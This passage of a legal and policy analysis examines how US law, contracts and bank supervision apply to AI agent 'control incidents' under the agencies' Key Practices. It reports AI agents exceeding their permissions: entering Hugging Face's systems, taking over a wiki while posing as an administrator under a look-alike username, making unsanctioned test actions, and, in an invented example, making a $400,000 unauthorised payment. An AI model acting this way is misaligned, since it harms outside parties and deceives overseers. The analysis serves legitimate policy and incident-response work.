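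Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill, DiMolfetta reported in November (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long extension (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He wants an amendment that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His party loses the Senate majority in January, which should make renewal easier.

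If the Act lapses, information that a company shared under it beforehand keeps its protection, so a report sent on 10 December would be safer than the same report sent on 12 December. Companies could still share information after a lapse, but would have to rely on other laws. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting.

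### Does the Act cover an agent with no attacker behind it?

An AI agent's action probably counts as a "cybersecurity threat" when it endangers a computer system. The U.S. Code (2024) defines the term as an action, taken through a computer system, that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data, for example by exposing or corrupting files. The definition does not require a human attacker. The entry of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems seems to fit, although a court could read "effort" as implying a person's purpose.

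Control incidents outside cybersecurity are hard to fit into rules about harm to information systems. An agent that moves a warehouse robot or pays an invoice without permission may not have harmed any such system. The 20 visa applications are a closer case, since Anthropic's model put unwanted entries into a government system, but the department said nobody had compromised the system.

The Act also protects only certain information. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2029*, the 2015 spending bill that contained the Act, defines a "cyber threat indicator" as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several listed things, including a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability and the harm an incident caused. A description of the flaw an agent exploited would qualify, but an account of why managers restarted the test probably would not, and neither would most of a root-cause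 analysis about training.

Miller (2021) told a House subcommittee that threat sharing differs from incident reporting because companies share threat information to prevent future attacks. A full report under practice 9 both reports an incident and shares threat information, so the Act may protect some of its paragraphs and not others. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to update them.

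Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists these protections for qualifying information: an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, limits on liability for sharing, and safeguards against losing legal privilege. The Act also restricts regulators' use of the information in enforcement. However, the U.S. Code allows state and local governments to use a cyber threat indicator for certain law enforcement purposes.

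The limit on liability is narrow. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a private company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator if the company followed the Act's conditions. A customer could not sue a developer for telling the government about a flaw in the customer's software, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the intrusion itself.

A company that reports to the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's designated system to get this immunity, and CISA (2024) covers sharing by other means separately. An email to NIST or the White House task force might therefore not qualify for it, though other protections could still apply. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

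### Freedom-of-information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, including reports from companies. An incident report that falls outside the 2015 Act may still be exempt under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer should ask for that promise before it sends a report. It cannot claim the exemption for facts it later publishes under practice 10.

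The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers stronger protection and has no expiry date. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security qualifying information with the required statement, the information is exempt from FOIA, and neither officials nor private claimants may use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent. To qualify, the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure. Information about an agent that entered a power company's network would probably qualify, but information about an escape that reached only a hobbyist's website would not.

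Neither law keeps the original evidence out of discovery, so a claimant who cannot get the report from an agency can still demand the developer's own logs.

### Is it safer to stay silent?

A company has the strongest case for staying silent about a near-miss or an incident inside a sealed laboratory, because nobody outside needs a warning and the law usually doesn't require a report. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2015 Act makes a company liable for choosing not to share.

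That provision does not remove duties under other laws. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce it, even if the original conduct was not negligent. If a developer learns that its agent has left code in a factory's control system and says nothing, it could be liable if the code injures someone the next day. The economic loss rule may protect the developer if the factory only loses money, but depending on that would be reckless.

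Concealing a security failure can also be a crime. In 2016, hackers took data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle with the states.

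Staying silent about an incident is usually not obstruction, and Sullivan's case depended on active deception during an investigation. But the FTC has confirmed that it is investigating AI companies, so a developer that misleads it about an incident would run a similar risk. Concealing an incident can also give victims more time to sue. The incident may become known anyway, because victims keep their own logs and employees talk about what happened.

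Healey argues that the government should base a report's deadline and contents on the actions and decisions the report is meant to prompt. The federal government has 13 separate incident forms and 10 websites, which suggests that nobody designed them around a common purpose.

His principle is useful for control incidents because it separates disclosures that companies tend to treat as one decision. A victim deciding whether to disconnect a server needs to know when the agent got in, how it did so and which accounts were affected, preferably within hours. An agency deciding whether to alert other companies needs to know which flaw the agent used. Neither needs an early theory about which manager was at fault. Researchers and standards bodies can wait weeks for a careful account of the cause, and by then the developer is less likely to publish a mistake that it later has to explain in court.

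Hoefer sees a shared factual record as the main benefit. One strange event is easy to dismiss, but many reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which behaviours rarely lead to harm. Insurers could then see which precautions reduce risk, and courts could distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. This would help developers that invest in effective controls and make it harder for any developer to claim that a familiar failure was unexpected.

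The argument for warning victims quickly is therefore much stronger than for publishing every near-miss. A prompt warning limits the loss the developer may have to pay for. Publishing a near-miss mostly helps competitors and the public, while the company bears the legal risk. Without a change in the law, companies will probably disclose fewer near-misses than would be useful.

### What would make reporting safer?

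The 2015 Act mainly protects the act of sharing, so renewing it would not be enough. Congress provided stronger protection in CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure reporting law. Reports under that law, and documents a company creates solely to prepare them, cannot be obtained in discovery or used as evidence in court. The law also exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws and preserves privilege.

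Organisations outside CIRCIA's mandatory rule can report incidents voluntarily (R Street Institute, 2022), and their reports get the same protections as mandatory ones. It is unclear how much a company can rely on those protections before the final rule, which Mascellino described in November as still waiting for the White House. CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that only threatened a system, and therefore most near-misses. It would usually exclude an unauthorised robot movement too.

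Congress could extend CIRCIA's evidence rule to control incidents and near-misses, whether or not they involve a computer intrusion. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a precedent. It lets hospitals send analyses of errors and near-misses to specialist organisations without making those analyses available to people who sue, though patients' medical records remain available. An equivalent rule for AI would protect the report but leave the agent's logs, permissions and instructions open to discovery.

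A smaller change would add control incidents to the 2015 Act's list of indicators. This would settle whether the Act covers an agent with no attacker behind it, but claimants could still use the developer's own copy of its report. The non-federal members of a working group suggested a similar addition for risks in technology supply chains in CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025).

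One objection to protecting these documents is that victims need them, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence about why its agent acted. Keeping the logs available would answer much of this objection, but an outsider may struggle to interpret millions of log entries without the developer's analysis. Congress could therefore protect the documents only if the company promptly warns everyone the agent affected, and withdraw the protection if the company knowingly left out important facts.

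## What does the document mean for deployers and for outsiders who are harmed?

The Key Practices give little direction to a company that uses another company's AI agent, and no legal rights to an outsider whom the agent harms. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, adding only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A deployer therefore has to identify which practices it can carry out and use its contract with the developer to cover the rest. An outsider usually has no contract with either company.

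The weak wording also makes the Key Practices less useful as evidence against a deployer in a negligence suit. A claimant who lost money because of a company's AI purchasing agent would do better to start with the May 2026 guidance for organisations that use agents. The October document would be stronger evidence against a deployer that lets a highly capable agent work for days without supervision, because that use closely resembles the tests the agencies had in mind.

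### Which practices can a deployer carry out?

A typical deployer rents access to a model, writes the agent's instructions and decides which accounts and tools the agent can use. The developer controls the model and often the machines that run it. A deployer can therefore carry out practices 2, 8, 9 and 10 mostly on its own, but needs the developer's help with parts of practices 1 and 3 to 7.

| Practice | What a deployer can do alone | What needs the developer |
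|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit the agent's access and write clear instructions | Restrict network traffic on the developer's machines |
| 2. Readiness | Run drills, set severity criteria and open a channel for reports | Arrange an audit of the developer's controls |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch what the agent does in the deployer's own systems | See alerts and activity that only the developer records |
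| 4. Checking the monitors | Test its own alerts | Find out how well the developer's monitors work |
| 5. Evidence | Save its own records | Get the developer's logs and the exact model version |
| 6. Shutdown | Revoke the agent's passwords and access keys | Stop an agent that is still running on the developer's machines |
| 7. Restart | Reduce permissions and retest | Confirm that the developer has fixed a fault in the model |
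| 8. Affected parties | Warn its own customers and suppliers | Identify outsiders whom only the developer's logs reveal |
| 9. Government | Send a notice | Check technical facts |
| 10. Public information | Publish an account of the incident | Clear details that the contract makes confidential |

All ten practices can apply to deployers, but some individual tasks make sense only for developers. For example, a customer that rents a model has no training run to monitor. The advice on shutting down and restarting tests is also mainly for developers, although a deployer could adapt it to an agent it already uses. But a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers takes on many of these tasks itself and may have no supplier to ask for help.

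Deployers can still do a lot without seeing inside the model. Johnson reports that security teams should also assess the host machine, the wider network and the software that connects a model to its tools, because controls at each of these layers can block unauthorised access or reveal strange behaviour. A deployer usually controls at least one of these layers. Item 1.9 recommends testing the agent's controls by attacking them, but a deployer may need the developer's permission to do this if the developer's terms of use forbid attempts to get round safeguards.

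It can also be unclear whose rules count. The agencies define a control incident by reference to the "operator", but do not make clear whether the operator of a rented agent is the customer, the developer or both. Suppose a customer tells an agent to copy a competitor's entire website, and the developer's rules forbid this. There was no control incident if the customer is the operator, because it instructed the action, but there may have been one if the developer is the operator. The two companies can avoid this dispute by naming the operator in their contract.

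### What the contract has to settle

The developer may notice a problem before its customer, because it can compare agents' behaviour across many customers. The contract should therefore state which events the developer must report to the customer, how soon and to whom. The customer should have a similar duty to report, since a fault that appears in its systems could soon affect other companies that use the same agent.

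Access to logs is harder to agree on. Deployers often want a developer to delete prompts and outputs quickly to protect confidential information, but quick deletion destroys evidence of what an agent did. One compromise is to keep the short deletion period but require the developer to preserve the logs as soon as either company reports an incident.

A deployer can usually cut an agent off from the deployer's own systems without asking anyone. But it also needs the right to have the developer stop the agent on the developer's side, and a promise that it will not owe a penalty for suspending the service in good faith. The developer will want its own right to suspend agents that look dangerous, so a deployer that relies on an agent to run its payroll should plan for the agent being suspended.

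Large developers are unlikely to let every customer inspect their systems. A customer can more realistically ask for an independent auditor's report, which a developer that follows item 2.4 may already have, and for the right to question the developer's engineers after an incident.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. In software contracts it often covers only claims by outsiders, such as copyright suits, so a deployer that also wants cover for its own losses needs a term that provides it. A liability cap limits what the developer can owe, often to one year's fees. Courts generally enforce caps between businesses, though many states make an exception for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not rely on its contract's limits if its failure to pass on an alarm was grossly negligent.

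A customer with enough bargaining power could also write individual Key Practices into the contract. For example, the developer could promise to maintain a way to terminate the agent quickly, as item 1.7 recommends. The promise would bind the developer even though the agencies' advice does not. A general promise to "follow the Key Practices" would be much harder to enforce, because the two companies could argue about what was possible and how severe the incident was. Smaller customers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, so contractual protection is mainly available to large companies.

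### An unauthorised payment under two sets of terms

In this invented example, a wholesaler pays a developer $60,000 a year for an agent that checks invoices. The agent can view the wholesaler's payment account to compare invoices with past payments. One day it sends $400,000 to a supplier for goods that never arrived. Nobody told it to pay, and no attacker was involved. The supplier becomes insolvent and the wholesaler recovers only $50,000, losing $350,000.

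The wholesaler's bank will probably not bear that loss. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business payments, a bank can generally treat a payment order as its customer's own if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The customer can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone the customer had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through the customer. That would be difficult for a wholesaler that had itself connected the agent to the account.

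The division of the loss between the wholesaler and the developer depends on their contract.

| | Developer's standard terms | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must tell the wholesaler | Only about breaches of the developer's own systems | Within 24 hours of detecting any unauthorised action by the agent |
| Wholesaler must tell the developer | No duty | Within 24 hours of discovering such an action |
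| Logs | Deleted after 30 days | Kept for a year and available within two days of a request |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Wholesaler | Developer, if the agent exceeded the permissions the wholesaler set |
| Developer's liability cap | $60,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer's likely payment | Nothing | $350,000 or nothing, depending on the cause |

Suppose the developer's monitor flags the payment on Friday night. Under the standard terms, the developer has no duty to tell the wholesaler, which sees the payment in its account on Monday and calls the bank too late to stop it. The wholesaler should tell its insurer promptly, since late notice can endanger a claim. The logs will be gone if it waits more than a month to ask for them. It will probably bear the entire $350,000 loss, because it agreed to be responsible for the agent's actions. Even if it proved that the developer had broken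 some other promise, the cap would leave it with a loss of at least $290,000.

Under the negotiated terms, the developer has to call by Saturday night. The bank may then be able to cancel the payment before it goes through, and nobody would lose the $400,000. If it is too late, the logs might show that the wholesaler had allowed the agent only to view the account, and that a faulty update from the developer let it make payments. The developer would then owe the full $350,000, which is below the cap. But if the wholesaler had given the agent full access because that was quicker to set up, the agent did not exceed its permissions and the wholesaler bears the loss.

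The contract's wording should also cover an agent that an attacker has hijacked. If hidden text in an invoice had caused the payment, the negotiated terms would still require notice, because they cover any unauthorised action. A contract that copied the agencies' definition of a control incident would not require notice, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. A customer should therefore not make that definition the only trigger for notice or compensation.

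Neither set of terms requires anyone to tell the government. The companies decide whether to do so, unless the payment also falls under one of the reporting laws.

### Banks as regulated deployers

A bank that uses agents has less freedom than the wholesaler, because examiners review how it manages risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in autumn 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework covers ordinary business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

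The OCC advises examiners to expect stronger controls where an agent's failure or misuse could do more damage. Such uses may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight, more independent checking and better plans for keeping the business running. Examiners can consider how much authority the bank has given the agent, and the OCC warns them against judging risk by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

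The simple payment agent in that example is probably too basic for the Key Practices to cover, but under the OCC's approach, a bank examiner could consider it one of the more serious risks.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The components begin with defining and documenting what the AI is for and what it may do. Others cover vendors, cybersecurity, testing, records and internal audit. The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bank should manage an agent's mistaken payment as an operational problem, using its existing procedures with extra attention to what AI changes.

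The framework is guidance for examiners and does not have the force of law. A 2021 OCC regulation bars examiners from criticising a bank merely for not following supervisory guidance. But the OCC can issue binding orders to stop unsafe or unsound banking practices. An examiner who finds that nobody controls a bank's payment agent could rely on that power without treating the framework as binding. A bank therefore has a much stronger reason to take the OCC's advice seriously than a wholesaler has to adopt the Key Practices.

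In the framework, the OCC refers to its own guidance on managing model risk and to the executive order that introduced the term "super intelligence", but it does not appear to cite the Key Practices. A bank could still use some of those practices, such as limiting an agent's access, to show an examiner that its controls are adequate.

A control incident can also trigger binding duties for banks and their service providers. Under another OCC regulation, a bank must notify the agency within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank's service providers must warn it as soon as possible about incidents that seriously disrupt their services for four hours or more. An agent that pays the wrong people without disrupting operations or services may trigger neither duty, so a bank still needs a notice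 clause in its contract with the developer.

Consumers with bank accounts are better protected than most people harmed by an AI agent. If a bank's agent wrongly takes money electronically from a consumer's account and the consumer reports it in time, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to investigate and correct the error. The consumer does not have to prove that the bank was careless or show who instructed the agent. The Act does not cover business accounts, whose owners must rely on commercial payment law and their agreement with the bank.

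### Updating an incident plan

Hengesbaugh, of Baker McKenzie, published advice on AI incidents on 19 October, three days after the agencies released the Key Practices. He based it on a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and did not address the Key Practices. His advice is still useful to deployers because he writes for organisations that have a cyber incident plan but have not updated it for AI.

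He recommends adding an AI procedure to the existing plan instead of creating a separate one. A large company already knows who leads its response, which outside firms to call and how to involve its lawyers. An AI incident may also overlap with a privacy or intellectual property problem, and two plans could leave staff unsure which to follow.

For the most sensitive uses, Hengesbaugh wants companies to decide in advance how they would detect an incident, stop a model from acting on unreliable outputs, and save evidence that can quickly disappear, including prompts, outputs, the agent's memory and the history of the tools it used. The wholesaler would need the same records to show whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. He also advises companies to start writing AI incident response into vendor contracts and to ask about it before they buy another company.

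Most of his examples of AI incidents fall outside the agencies' definition. They include someone poisoning a model's training data, unsafe output reaching patients and a biased system disadvantaging job applicants. A deployer that followed only his examples might prepare well for bad answers but overlook an agent that makes payments nobody requested. A deployer that followed only the Key Practices would have the opposite problem. A single plan should cover both, and staff should be able to start using it before they know whether an attacker was involved.

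### Does the document leave victims exposed?

Parnes argued on 3 December that the agencies' playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". He co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems. Mitiga could gain business if potential victims spent more on their own defences, so his criticism should be checked against the playbook itself.

The guidance addresses outsiders in item 2.3, which covers reporting channels, and in practice 8, which covers contact with affected parties. If a developer follows this advice well, a victim will hear from the developer early and know whom to contact.

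However, a reporting channel is of little use to a victim who does not know whose agent caused the damage. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. From 26 May, some of them posed as one of the site's administrators, using a username in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one. The takeover became public only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier. Anyone running the wiki would have had no obvious reason to contact OpenAI.

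Even a victim who identifies the model may contact the wrong organisation. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. An OpenAI model took the other two. The open-source maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code could have complained to the model's developer, but the institute was running the test and might have been the only organisation with the relevant records. Item 2.3 would work better if developers and evaluators agreed to forward reports to each other.

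The best reply to Parnes is that no voluntary document could have given victims a right to compensation. Victims can also use older guidance. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company can follow NIST's general guide to security incidents, which applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

His criticism is more persuasive as a complaint about what the agencies chose to cover. They could have advised potential victims on how to recognise an agent's activity, what evidence to save and how to find out who was running it. Future work may not fill this gap either, since the plans NIST listed in November did not mention outsiders who are neither developers, deployers nor users. Its planned update of the general incident guide would be a sensible place to add advice for them.

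### What an injured outsider can demand

Any demand that an outsider can enforce has to rest on a law other than the Key Practices, and often needs a court order.

| What the outsider wants | Can it insist? |
|---|---|
| A prompt warning | Not under the Key Practices, though other laws may require one, for example when personal data leaks |
| An answer through a reporting channel | No |
| The agent's logs | Usually only through a court |
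| Suspension of the agent | Only with a court order |
| Compensation | Only by proving a legal claim, such as negligence, or reaching a settlement |
| Payment under the developer's indemnity to a deployer | Usually no |

An outsider normally cannot enforce a contract between two other companies, even if the developer promised in it to tell its customer about an incident within 24 hours and to pay for the damage. Commercial contracts often expressly exclude outsiders' rights. The liability cap doesn't bind the outsider either, because the outsider never agreed to it. If the wholesaler's agent had damaged a stranger's computer system, the stranger could sue for the full loss, and the two companies could argue afterwards about who should pay.

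An outsider that does not yet know whom to sue can sue an unnamed defendant in federal court and ask the judge for early permission to demand records from an internet or cloud provider. New York and Texas also let courts order some disclosure before a lawsuit begins. The outsider should first save its own logs, then send any company it suspects a written request to preserve evidence. The request does not entitle the outsider to see the records, but it makes destroying them much harder for the company to excuse.

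When a deployer's agent causes the harm, the deployer is often the easier company to pursue. It chose the agent's task and permissions, and the victim may already be its customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind American courts, and a case about a chatbot's bad advice is much simpler than one about an agent that enters another company's network.

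The developer may be the better company to sue if a fault in the model caused the harm or the deployer has little money. An outsider with evidence against both companies can sue both. In some states, it can then collect its full loss from either one. In others, each company pays only its own share, so the outsider bears the risk that one of them cannot pay.
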